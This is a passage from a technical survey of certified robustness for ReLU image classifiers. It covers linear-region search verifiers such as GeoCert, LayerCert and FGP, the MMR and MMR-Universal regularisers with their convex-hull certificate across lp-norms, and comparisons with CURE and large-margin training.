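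This conclusion fits MNIST better. With one hidden layer and MMR, the mean certified radius is 0.22, below the test size of 0.3, while KW certifies a radius more than twice the test size. Fashion-MNIST falls in between, with certified radii of 0.30 for one hidden layer and 0.56 for ten, at the same test size.

The evidence for convolutional networks is indirect, because the comparison of mean radii covers only fully connected ones. The exact-radius rates show that a region boundary is almost always closer than the decision hyperplane, but they do not measure how close it is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other certifiers can prove MMR-trained models robust, so their objection applies to the certificate, not the regulariser.

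### Checking the neighbouring regions

Croce and colleagues sketch a way to extend the certificate beyond $Q(x)$. The method first sorts the boundaries of $Q(x)$ by their distance from $x$. Let $u$ be the distance to the decision boundary inside $Q(x)$, or infinity if there is none. The certified radius starts at the distance to the nearest region boundary. If that distance is smaller than $u$, the method tries to extend the radius beyond $Q(x)$.

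1. Cross the nearest boundary. To do this, flip the entry of $\Sigma$ that belongs to its ReLU and recompute $V$ and $a$ for the later layers. This gives the region $R$ on the other side.
2. Compute the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary inside $R$. If it is smaller than $u$, it becomes the new $u$.
3. Add the boundaries of $R$ to the sorted list and find the nearest one not yet crossed.
4. If $u$ is smaller than the distance to that boundary, $u$ is the exact radius. Otherwise, raise the certified radius to that distance and repeat.

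Raising the radius is safe because a straight path from $x$ stays in the regions already checked if it is too short to reach the next boundary.

In the two-unit network with 4 added to score A, this procedure finds the exact $l_2$ radius of 0.849, which the theorem does not give. The certified radius starts at 0.6, the distance to the boundary $h_2=0$, and $u$ starts at 0.849. Beyond that boundary the score gap is $h_1+4=3x_1+4x_2+2$. The gap formula equals 9 at $x=(1,1)$ and its gradient has length 5, so the scores can't tie there within a distance of $9/5=1.8$, and $u$ stays the same. The next region boundary is at distance 1, which is more than $u$, so the search stops after one extra region.

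On the trained networks, Croce and colleagues searched at most five neighbouring regions. This raised the mean certified radius by 6% to 37% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but left it unchanged on traffic signs, where there was almost no room for improvement. After the search, the radius was 94% of KW's on the ten-layer Fashion-MNIST network trained with MMR, but only 42% on the one-layer MNIST network.

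Five is small compared with the number of neighbours a region has. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proved that in a fully connected network with $d$ inputs and $n_1$ units in the first hidden layer, every region has at least $\min(n_1,d)$ neighbours, except for degenerate choices of weights. The one-layer MNIST network has 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, so each of its regions has between 784 and 1,024 neighbours. For deeper networks, the paper showed that the average number of neighbours is at most $2d$ and approaches this limit as the network grows. In its experiments, regions containing data points tended to have more neighbours than other regions.

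### GeoCert: searching outward until the class changes

GeoCert, by Jordan and colleagues, continues the search until it finds the exact radius. It keeps a priority queue of facets, the flat sides of the polytopes, ordered by distance from $x$. The queue starts with the facets of the polytope that contains $x$, including any part of the decision boundary inside it. GeoCert repeatedly removes the closest facet. If that facet is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the robustness radius. Otherwise, GeoCert adds the facets of the polytope on the other side.

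This works because any two polytopes that meet share a whole face. Each facet therefore borders at most two polytopes, and crossing it flips a single ReLU unless the weights are degenerate. When GeoCert removes a facet at distance $r$, it has already ruled out any decision boundary closer than $r$, so an interrupted search still gives a certified radius.

The theorem requires only distances to hyperplanes, but GeoCert uses distances to facets, which can be much larger. The two-unit example shows this in the $l_\infty$ norm, where the robustness radius is 0.75 and both region boundaries are closer to $x$ than that. Beyond $h_1=0$ the first unit is off, so score A is constant at 4 and the classes tie where $h_2=4$. That hyperplane passes within 0.143 of $x$, but the classes tie on it only where $h_1\le0$. The closest such point is $(0.56,\,0.08)$, at distance 0.92, so it doesn't affect the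 radius.

GeoCert finds the 0.92 by minimising the distance subject to all the inequalities that define the region. This is a linear program for $l_\infty$ and $l_1$, and a quadratic program for $l_2$. If an adversarial example is already known, GeoCert can skip many of these programs, because facets farther away than that example can't lead to a closer one.

A further refinement changes the order of the queue. If the score gap between the predicted class and class $j$ is $g_j$, and $L_j$ bounds how fast that gap can change, the priority of a point $y$ is

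$$\|x-y\|+\min_{j}\frac{g_j(y)}{L_j}.$$

The second term estimates the remaining distance from $y$ to the decision boundary. With this term, GeoCert postpones or skips directions in which the predicted class scores far above every other class.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. With 40 hidden units, GeoCert took 22 seconds per image on average to compute the exact $l_2$ radius, and the MIP verifier took 6. With 70 hidden units, the times were 4.8 and 4.0 seconds. GeoCert did better when neither method had time to finish. On a network with three layers of 20 units and a five-minute limit, it certified a larger radius than MIP on every image. Part of this lead comes from the test design, because MIP was run only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. On one image, GeoCert reached 2.25 and MIP reached 2.

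### Searching layer by layer

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the number of programs by using the order of the layers. The first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space into large regions, and each later layer divides those regions further, so the regions form a tree. Their method, LayerCert, searches this tree from the top and divides a large region only when it is the closest one still unexplored. The programs near the top are small because they include only the constraints from the first layers.

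GeoCert's programs include the constraints from every layer, and it may compute the distance to the same region several times, once from each neighbour. Lim and colleagues proved that, if both methods order regions by distance, each program LayerCert solves can be matched to its own program in GeoCert with at least as many constraints.

The tree also lets LayerCert discard many regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the part of the ball inside a large region, LayerCert skips that region and everything below it in the tree. It can also use CROWN, a verifier that bounds the score gap from below by a linear function. Where this function is positive, the class can't change, so the search can start at the edge of the remaining half-space instead of at $x$.

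The tests used 100 images of the digits 1 and 7 and twelve small networks, in the $l_\infty$ norm. On a network with three layers of 20 units, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 programs per image in 212 seconds. Basic LayerCert solved 1,618 in 63 seconds, and LayerCert with both kinds of pruning solved 613 in 23 seconds. Across the twelve networks, this last version was between 2.6 and 10 times faster than GeoCert. The largest networks had only 200 hidden units, and some runs still reached the limit of 30 minutes per image.

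### Fast Geometric Projections

Fast Geometric Projections (FGP), by Fromherz and colleagues, uses only the closed-form distance to a hyperplane, instead of convex programs, to check whether the class can change within a given $\epsilon$. Starting with $Q(x)$, it processes each region in its queue in two steps.

1. It measures the distance to each decision hyperplane. If one is closer than $\epsilon$, it runs the network on the nearest point of that hyperplane. If the class changes or ties there, FGP has found an adversarial example and returns "not robust". If not, it returns "unknown".
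2. It measures the distance to each region boundary and adds the region beyond every boundary closer than $\epsilon$, unless it has already visited that region.

If the queue runs empty, FGP returns "robust". This answer is reliable because a hyperplane is never farther away than the facet it contains, so FGP can't miss a region that reaches into the ball, though it may also visit regions outside the ball.

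In the two-unit example, FGP proves robustness for $l_2$ perturbations of size 0.84, just below the exact radius. In $l_\infty$ it fails to prove robustness at size 0.73, although the true radius is 0.75. After crossing $h_1=0$, it finds the decision hyperplane at distance 0.143, runs the network on the nearest point, $(1.143,\,0.857)$, and gets class A. GeoCert would then solve a linear program to rule out a tie elsewhere on the hyperplane, but FGP returns "unknown".

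On four adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 test images each, the number of unknown results fell from 40 to 15 when the search continued after an inconclusive hyperplane.

### Region search on networks trained with MMR

A region search's running time depends on how many regions reach into the ball, and MMR directly reduces this number. Fromherz and colleagues measured the effect on 100 test images per network, with $\epsilon=0.25$ in $l_2$ and a two-minute limit per image. The last column counts the images for which FGP returned "robust", "not robust" or "unknown", or timed out.

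| Network (layers × units) | Training | FGP, median (s) | GeoCert, median (s) | FGP results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | AT | 0.012 | 11.0 | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | AT | 6.7 | over 120 | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | MMR | 0.025 | 54.85 | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 200 | MMR | 0.087 | over 120 | 66 / 12 / 3 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | MMR | 0.057 | over 120 | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 |

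On the Fashion-MNIST network with four layers of 200 units, FGP was about 2,000 times faster than GeoCert, which timed out on 41 images. The MIP verifier timed out on every image for all three MMR networks. FGP proved that the four-layer network classifies 73% of the images correctly and robustly, and attacks showed that the true figure is at most 76%.

FGP ran more than 100 times faster on this network, which has 800 hidden units, than on the larger adversarially trained network, which has 120. The datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but such a large speedup on a network with more units is hard to explain without the training method.

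For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Fromherz and colleagues used the RS loss, which let them regularise more strongly. FGP settled all 100 images at $\epsilon=0.1$ with a median time of 0.058 seconds, but the network classified only 27% of them both correctly and robustly.

Fromherz and colleagues conclude that ERAN gains less from MMR than the two region searches, GeoCert and FGP, do. ERAN computes a set that encloses all the values each layer can take, and uses an exact solver if this set is too large to settle the question. On four adversarially trained MNIST networks, with $\epsilon=0.01$ in $l_\infty$, ERAN's median time was 18 to 71 times shorter than GeoCert's. On two Fashion-MNIST networks trained with MMR, ERAN was slower than GeoCert, with median times of 0.98 seconds against 0.75 for six layers of 100 units, and 2.10 against 1.31 for ten. FGP took 0.012 and 0.021 seconds.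 However, the MMR networks were also much larger, and ERAN has to process every layer even when the whole ball lies inside one region.

FGP returned more unknown results in $l_\infty$, with 8 and 7 on these two networks. The nearest point on a hyperplane is often not unique in this norm, and FGP tests only one of the candidates.

A version of FGP with a priority queue computes certified radii, so a longer region search can be compared with KW. Liu and colleagues point out that, for ReLU networks, KW gives the same certificates as Fast-Lin, the verifier by Weng and colleagues. On three large, adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks, a minute of region search certified mean $l_2$ radii of 0.124, 0.134 and 0.083, while Fast-Lin certified 0.078, 0.092 and 0.021 in under two seconds. A single region can't improve on KW unless the pixel limits help, but searching many regions can, though it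 takes more computation.

### Enumerating every region

Verifiers for control systems go further and list all the regions in a given domain. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts from the region containing one input, crosses each of its facets into a neighbouring region, and repeats this for every new region. It eventually reaches every region because they are all connected through their neighbours. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same affine description of each region to check functions that separate a system's safe and unsafe states.

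The fastest recent tool is Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use to prove that a control system returns to its resting state. Like LayerCert, it follows the tree of regions from layer to layer. Branches never share a region, so separate processors can explore them without coordinating.

On a network for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs and 300 hidden units, Hyperlyve listed all 39,835 regions in 8 seconds. RPM took 350 seconds, and Relucent, another tool from 2026, took 1,212. On a network with eight inputs and 512 hidden units, Hyperlyve listed 6.37 million regions in under 16 minutes, while the other two did not finish within an hour.

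These networks have far fewer inputs than an image classifier, which has 784 for MNIST. By the theorem of Gaines and Bi, a region of a network with eight inputs has at most 16 neighbours on average. The number of regions also grows steeply with the input dimension. For random networks with $m$ hidden units and $p$ inputs, Yarbrough and colleagues cite an expected number of order $m^p/p!$. Their experiments use at most ten inputs.

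## Can one regulariser give guarantees for every lp-norm at once?

The original MMR enlarges distances in one chosen norm, but a network that resists small perturbations in that norm may be vulnerable to small perturbations in another. For example, an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1 stops an attacker from turning a black pixel white, but an $l_1$ limit of 1 allows it. Croce and Hein extended the regulariser to every $l_p$-norm with $p\ge1$. Their version, MMR-Universal, penalises small distances only in the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms and uses a geometric theorem to cover the norms in between.

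### Certified in one norm, unproven in the others

To measure robustness in several norms, Croce and Hein let the attacker choose any perturbation from the union of three balls, one each for $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$. An image counts as certified only if verifiers prove that all three balls are safe. On MNIST the radii are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, so no ball contains another. The table gives the attack and certified errors, in per cent, for three small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images.

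| Training | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KW for $l_\infty$ | 3.6 / 100 | 2.8 / 100 | 4.4 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 100 |
| KW for $l_2$ | 2.4 / 100 | 2.3 / 6.6 | 10.3 / 10.3 | 10.3 / 100 |
| MMR+AT for $l_\infty$ | 3.6 / 100 | 2.4 / 100 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 4.1 / 100 |

Attacks on the first network succeed for only 4.8% of the images, even with all three balls available, so the network may well be robust, but the verifiers can't certify any image for the union. Other networks are vulnerable in norms they weren't trained for. An MNIST network trained with MMR for $l_2$ has a certified error of 14.3% in that norm, but $l_\infty$ attacks succeed on 78.6% of the images. On traffic signs, the network trained with KW for $l_\infty$ has a certified error of 36.6% in that norm, but $l_1$ attacks succeed on 87.8% of the images.

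Attacks in different norms also find different perturbations. When Croce and Hein attacked plain networks with PGD on the four datasets, none of the $l_1$ adversarial examples lay in the $l_\infty$-ball, and none of the $l_\infty$ examples lay in the $l_1$-ball.

### The largest ball inside the union

Suppose a classifier keeps its prediction on an $l_1$-ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and an $l_\infty$-ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$, with $\epsilon_\infty<\epsilon_1<d\,\epsilon_\infty$ so that neither contains the other. Any perturbation that changes the class must then have an $l_1$ norm of at least $\epsilon_1$ and an $l_\infty$ norm of at least $\epsilon_\infty$. Converting each condition separately into a bound on the $l_p$ norm gives a guaranteed radius of

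$$\max\big\{\epsilon_\infty,\ \epsilon_1\,d^{\,(1-p)/p}\big\}.$$

For $l_2$ on MNIST, where $d=784$, this is the larger of 0.1 and $1/28\approx0.036$, so the $l_1$ guarantee adds nothing. Croce and Hein computed the exact radius by using both conditions together:

$$\min_{z\notin B_1\cup B_\infty}\|z\|_p=\big(\epsilon_\infty^p+(d-1)\,t^p\big)^{1/p},\qquad t=\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty}{d-1}.$$

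The MNIST value is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2/783}\approx0.105$, which is hardly an improvement and far below the desired 0.3. The perturbation that attains it changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.00115.

### The convex hull

If the classifier is affine, that perturbation does not change the predicted class. It is the average of two others, each well inside a safe ball. One changes only the single pixel, by 0.2, so its $l_1$ norm is 0.2. The other changes each of the remaining pixels by 0.0023, so its $l_\infty$ norm is 0.0023. The gap between two class scores is then affine, so its value at the average of two points is the average of its values at those points. The predicted class is ahead at both points, so it is also ahead at their average.

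The same holds for any weighted average of safe perturbations. An affine classifier that is safe on both balls is therefore safe on their convex hull $C$, the set of all such averages. Croce and Hein proved that

$$\min_{z\notin C}\|z\|_p=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\big(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. On MNIST the ratio is exactly 10, so $\alpha=0$ and the $l_2$ radius is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.316$, three times the radius from the union.

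The distance formula for hyperplanes explains where this expression comes from. Each face of $C$ lies on a hyperplane $\langle v,z\rangle=1$ that does not enter the interior of either ball. Its $l_1$-distance from the centre is $1/\|v\|_\infty$ and its $l_\infty$-distance is $1/\|v\|_1$, so

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\frac1{\epsilon_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|v\|_1\le\frac1{\epsilon_\infty}.$$

The $l_p$-distance to a hyperplane is $1/\|v\|_q$, so the nearest hyperplane has the largest $\|v\|_q$. For a given sum of absolute entries, $\|v\|_q$ grows as the weight concentrates in fewer entries, but no entry can exceed $1/\epsilon_1$. The maximising $v$ therefore has $k=\lfloor\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty\rfloor$ entries equal to $1/\epsilon_1$, one more equal to the remainder $\alpha/\epsilon_1$, and zeros elsewhere. This gives $\|v\|_q=(k+\alpha^q)^{1/q}/\epsilon_1$, and substituting $k=\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha$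 yields the theorem. Croce and Hein reach the same $v$ by working out which corners of the two balls can share a face.

The radius from the hull does not depend on the dimension $d$ because $v$ has at most $k+1$ nonzero entries. On MNIST $v$ has ten, and the smallest $l_2$ perturbation that reaches the boundary of $C$ changes ten pixels by 0.1 each. The radius from the union shrinks as $d$ grows because the smallest perturbation that leaves the union changes one pixel by $\epsilon_\infty$ and spreads a fixed total change over all the others. For $l_2$, the hull's advantage is greatest when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty=\sqrt d$. At that ratio, the hull's radius is about 3.8 times the union's for MNIST and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs.

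Croce and Hein chose the $l_1$ radii for their experiments so that the hull would contain a slightly larger $l_2$-ball than the one they tested.

| Dataset | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_\infty$ | $l_2$ radius of the hull | Tested $\epsilon_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0.217 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

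### Why the classifier has to be affine

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a similar averaging result for linear classifiers and constructed an example in which it fails for nonlinear ones. Each data point has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature that equals $y$ about 98% of the time, and $d$ weak features, each Gaussian with mean $2y/\sqrt d$ and standard deviation 1. The attacker can use either an $l_1$ perturbation of size 3 or an $l_\infty$ perturbation of size $3/\sqrt d$. A suitable nonlinear classifier has at most 35% error against this attacker.

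An attacker can combine a third of the $l_1$ budget with two thirds of the $l_\infty$ budget. The $l_1$ part sets the strong feature to zero, and the $l_\infty$ part shifts the means of the weak features to zero. The input then no longer depends on the label, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. This combined perturbation lies in the convex hull of the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ balls, and the nonlinear classifier does much better against perturbations from either ball alone.

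Trained networks seem closer to the affine case. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever attack, $l_1$ or $l_\infty$, raised the loss more. It classified 61.1% of the images correctly under the union of these attacks and 58.0% under mixtures of them. This evidence comes from attacks, however, and a certificate requires the network to be exactly affine.

### A certificate for every p

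Linear regions meet that requirement. Let $\rho_1$ be the smaller of the region distance and the decision distance at $x$, both measured in $l_1$, and define $\rho_\infty$ in the same way for $l_\infty$. No region boundary or decision hyperplane enters the interior of the $l_1$-ball of radius $\rho_1$ or the $l_\infty$-ball of radius $\rho_\infty$. Each of these hyperplanes therefore has both balls on one side, and so also their hull. Combining this with the two-case theorem, Croce and Hein obtain

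$$r_p(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\rho_1}{\big(\rho_1/\rho_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\big)^{1/q}}\qquad\text{for all } 1<p<\infty$$

at every correctly classified $x$, where $\alpha$ is now the fractional part of $\rho_1/\rho_\infty$.

In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, with its original scores, $\rho_1=2/7\approx0.286$ and $\rho_\infty=0.25$. Their ratio is $8/7$, so $\alpha=1/7$, and the formula gives an $l_2$ radius of 0.283, the same as the exact radius computed from the $l_2$ distances. The formula is exact here because the same hyperplane is nearest in both norms and, in two dimensions, its $l_1$- and $l_\infty$-distances determine the sizes of both its weights. With 784 pixels, many hyperplanes have the same two distances, so the formula has to use the smallest $l_2$-distance among them and can underestimate the radius.

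For any single $p$, computing the region and decision distances in that norm gives a radius at least as large as the new certificate's. But the new certificate covers every $p$ at once with two numbers, which justifies training on only two norms.

The radii of the balls have to come from the distances to the region boundaries and decision boundaries. If KW certifies an $l_1$-ball and an $l_\infty$-ball that cross region boundaries, the network may not be affine on their convex hull, and only the weaker formula for their union applies.

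### The regulariser

MMR-Universal uses the distances $d_B^{\,i}$ and $\overline{d_D^{\,i}}$ from the single-norm formula, with a second subscript for the norm. With $K$ classes, it is

$$\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}}\lambda_p\left[\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_{B,p}^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_p}\Big)+\frac1{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\overline{d_{D,p}^{\,i}}(x)}{\gamma_p}\Big)\right].$$

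The regulariser is a weighted sum of single-norm regularisers for $l_1$ and $l_\infty$. Each norm has its own weight $\lambda_p$ and threshold $\gamma_p$, and the same threshold applies to both region boundaries and decision hyperplanes. The training loss has no $l_2$ term and uses no adversarial examples.

For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the $l_1$- and $l_\infty$-distances have the same numerator, but the $l_1$-distance divides it by the largest absolute weight and the $l_\infty$-distance by the sum of the absolute weights. The $l_1$ terms therefore penalise reliance on a few pixels, while the $l_\infty$ terms penalise many small weights that add up. After a grid search, Croce and Hein weighted the $l_\infty$ terms more heavily, with $\lambda_\infty$ between 4 and 13 times $\lambda_1$.

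### Results on the union of three balls

Croce and Hein compared MMR-Universal with ten other schemes: plain training; AT, KW, MMR and MMR+AT, each used separately for $l_2$ and $l_\infty$; and adversarial training on the strongest of three attacks, one per norm. All the networks have the same small convolutional architecture as in the earlier experiments. The figures below are percentages, and the last column gives the best result among the ten.

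| Dataset | Clean error, MMR for $l_\infty$ / for $l_2$ | Clean error, MMR-Universal | Union, attack / certified error | Lowest certified error of other schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.65 / 2.57 | 3.04 | 12.4 / 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.51 / 12.85 | 18.57 | 43.5 / 52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 13.32 / 14.21 | 15.98 | 51.6 / 52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.61 / 40.93 | 46.96 | 63.8 / 64.6 | 98.0 |

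MMR-Universal is the only scheme with a useful guarantee on all four datasets. On traffic signs, its certified error is also below the attack error of nine of the ten other networks, so it is provably more robust than those nine on the test images. The exception is adversarial training on three norms, which has an attack error of 45.2%. This scheme has a lower attack error than MMR-Universal on every dataset, including 4.9% against 12.4% on MNIST, but the verifiers certify none of its images for the union. MMR-Universal is easier to certify but also easier to attack, as was the case with single-norm MMR.

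The $l_2$ results are the best evidence for the hull argument. MMR-Universal has no $l_2$ term in its loss, yet its certified $l_2$ error is lower than that of MMR trained for $l_2$ on three of the four datasets, for example 10.4% against 14.3% on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST its error is higher, 37.4% against 33.2%.

The regulariser has to include both the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tried combining MMR for one norm with adversarial training for the other. With MMR for $l_\infty$ and adversarial training for $l_1$, the certified error is 100% in both $l_1$ and $l_2$. With MMR for $l_1$ and adversarial training for $l_\infty$, it is 15.7% in $l_1$ and 25.4% in $l_2$, but 100% in $l_\infty$.

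The errors in the table come from the KW and MIP verifiers, not the new certificate, and they cover only three norms, not every $p$. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the $l_p$-ball lies inside the $l_2$-ball of the same radius, so the $l_2$ result on MNIST also covers these norms at radius 0.3. For $p$ above 2, the guarantee is weaker. At $p=3$, the hull would give a radius of 0.215, but the three certified balls guarantee only about 0.122.

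Some of the certified error comes from the limits of the verifiers. As in the single-norm experiments, MIP is too slow for $l_1$ and $l_2$ because its preprocessing does not help outside $l_\infty$, so those bounds rely on KW alone. On MNIST, the $l_1$ attack error is 6.4% and the $l_1$ certified error is 20.8%. This difference accounts for the whole gap between attack and certified error in the union result.

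### The price in accuracy

MMR-Universal has a higher clean error than single-norm MMR on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it misclassifies 46.96% of the unperturbed images, about twice as many as the plain network (23.29%). Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also has a higher clean error when it uses attacks in all three norms (35.4%) than when it uses $l_\infty$ attacks alone (27.1%).

Part of the conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on the same kind of data as in their counterexample, every classifier averages at least 50% error over the two attacks for some pairs of $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ budgets. An $l_1$ perturbation of size 2 can reverse the strong feature, and an $l_\infty$ perturbation of twice the weak features' mean can reverse all the weak features. Inputs labelled $+1$ under one attack then have the same distribution as inputs labelled $-1$ under the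 other. The data are artificial, so the theorem does not show how much of the loss on real images is unavoidable.

### The hull in adversarial training

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, used the theorem to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training against several norms. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limits are 12 in $l_1$, 0.5 in $l_2$ and 8/255 in $l_\infty$. The largest $l_2$-ball inside the union of the $l_1$- and $l_\infty$-balls has radius 0.22, which is below the 0.5 limit, but the largest inside the union's convex hull has radius about 0.61, which is above it. They therefore dropped the $l_2$ attack and trained each batch on either an $l_1$ or an $l_\infty$ attack, favouring the norm in which the network was currently doing worse.

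They started from a network trained for $l_\infty$ and trained it for three more epochs, at 160 seconds per epoch. The network then classified 42.2% of the images correctly under attacks from all three balls. Training on the strongest of three attacks gave the same accuracy but took 466 seconds per epoch. Accuracy under $l_2$ attacks was 68.1% without $l_2$ training and 67.0% with it.

Croce and Hein also tested the theorem's prediction on deep networks, which are not affine over balls of this size. They varied the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ limits while keeping their product roughly constant. Under the hull formula, the $l_2$ robustness should then stay about the same, whereas the radius guaranteed by the union ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured $l_2$ robustness barely changed, so the hull formula is a good rule of thumb for these networks, but it does not give a guarantee. *Deep Adversarial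 Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) also builds on the theorem to search for networks that resist both $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks, again without certificates.

### Later certified training for several norms

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) applies it to several norms. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting $l_2$ radii with norm inequalities gives state-of-the-art $l_\infty$ certificates from smoothing. The conversion divides the radius by $\sqrt d$, so an $l_2$ radius of 0.3 on MNIST becomes an $l_\infty$ radius of only 0.011.

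The closest successor to MMR-Universal is CURE, by Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They describe it as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, although MMR-Universal came five years earlier. CURE uses interval arithmetic instead of linear regions and the hull. For each training image, it finds an adversarial example and bounds the class scores on a small box around that example. It does this once for $l_2$ and once for $l_\infty$ and trains on the larger loss. An extra term makes the two sets of bounds similar on images that interval arithmetic already certifies, so that progress in one norm does not undo progress in the other.

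The table compares certified errors on the union, in per cent. The rows marked "$l_\infty$ only" show a recent single-norm method that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Dataset and training | Radii ($l_1$, $l_2$, $l_\infty$) | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0 | 20.8 |
| MNIST, $l_\infty$ only | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, CURE | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
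| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 47.0 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ only | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 20.8 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 24.0 | 38.8 |

On MNIST, CURE is evaluated on the same $l_1$- and $l_\infty$-balls as MMR-Universal and a larger $l_2$-ball, yet its certified error is about an eighth as large. On CIFAR-10 only the $l_\infty$ radius matches, and the certified errors for that norm alone are 38.8% for CURE and 63.8% for MMR-Universal. The training method doesn't explain all of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues also used a seven-layer network and the newer verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which handles all three norms.

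The single-norm $l_\infty$ baseline also does far better than MMR-Universal, so training for one norm does not always produce the failure that Croce and Hein found in 2019. The failure does reappear at larger radii. On MNIST with radii of 2, 1 and 0.3, the baseline has a certified error of 61.5% on the union, compared with 29.5% for CURE. A network trained only for $l_2$ fails even at the smaller radii, with a certified error of 97.4% on MNIST.

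The convex hull of CURE's $l_1$- and $l_\infty$-balls contains an $l_2$-ball of radius only 0.316 on MNIST and about 0.063 on CIFAR-10, so the hull theorem could not have guaranteed the $l_2$ radii of 0.5 and 0.25 that Jiang and colleagues certify. They left $l_1$ out of the training because certification in that norm has looser bounds and takes more computation. MMR-Universal avoids this difficulty during training because the distance to a hyperplane is as easy to compute in $l_1$ as in $l_\infty$.

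Much of the field still works with a single norm. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) studies training methods based on interval arithmetic and considers only $l_\infty$-balls. The experiments in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) also use only $l_\infty$-balls.

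## How do other margin-based defences measure and enlarge the margin?

Inside one linear region, the distance to a rival class is the score gap divided by the slope of that gap. Most other margin-based defences work on the same ratio and differ mainly in whether they measure the slope at the input, in a ball around it, or over the whole input space. Max-Margin Adversarial training instead searches for the decision boundary with an attack, without using the slope.

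### A linearised distance at any layer

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the margin between two classes as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes their scores equal. Finding it is intractable for a deep network, so they replace each score with its linear approximation at $x$. For an image with true class $y$, the loss is

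$$\max_{s\neq y}\ \max\left(0,\ \gamma-\frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_s(x)\|_q}\right),$$

or the sum over the rival classes in place of the outer maximum. In a ReLU network the gradients are the rows of $V^{(L+1)}$, so the smallest fraction is the signed decision distance, and the loss equals $\gamma$ times MMR's decision term. It has no region term, so nothing checks whether the linear approximation still holds at the decision boundary. The loss therefore gives no guarantee, and networks that Croce and colleagues trained with the decision term alone had smaller certified radii.

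Elsayed and colleagues also apply the loss to hidden layers, taking gradients with respect to the layer's values instead of the pixels. One can infer little about distances between images from a large distance in a hidden layer without also bounding how fast the layer's values change with the input.

Two shortcuts keep the computation manageable. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the loss uses only the strongest rival class. Training also treats the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient for the weights, which avoids second derivatives. Each update then raises the score gap but does not directly reduce the slope, and part of the update may scale up all the scores, which does not move any decision boundary. Treating the denominator as a constant made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

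The threshold $\gamma$ works differently from MMR's. Elsayed and colleagues set it to 200 or 1,000 on MNIST, where two images with pixels between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 apart in $l_2$. The hinge at the input layer should therefore stay active for almost every image, because the network couldn't reach a radius that large.

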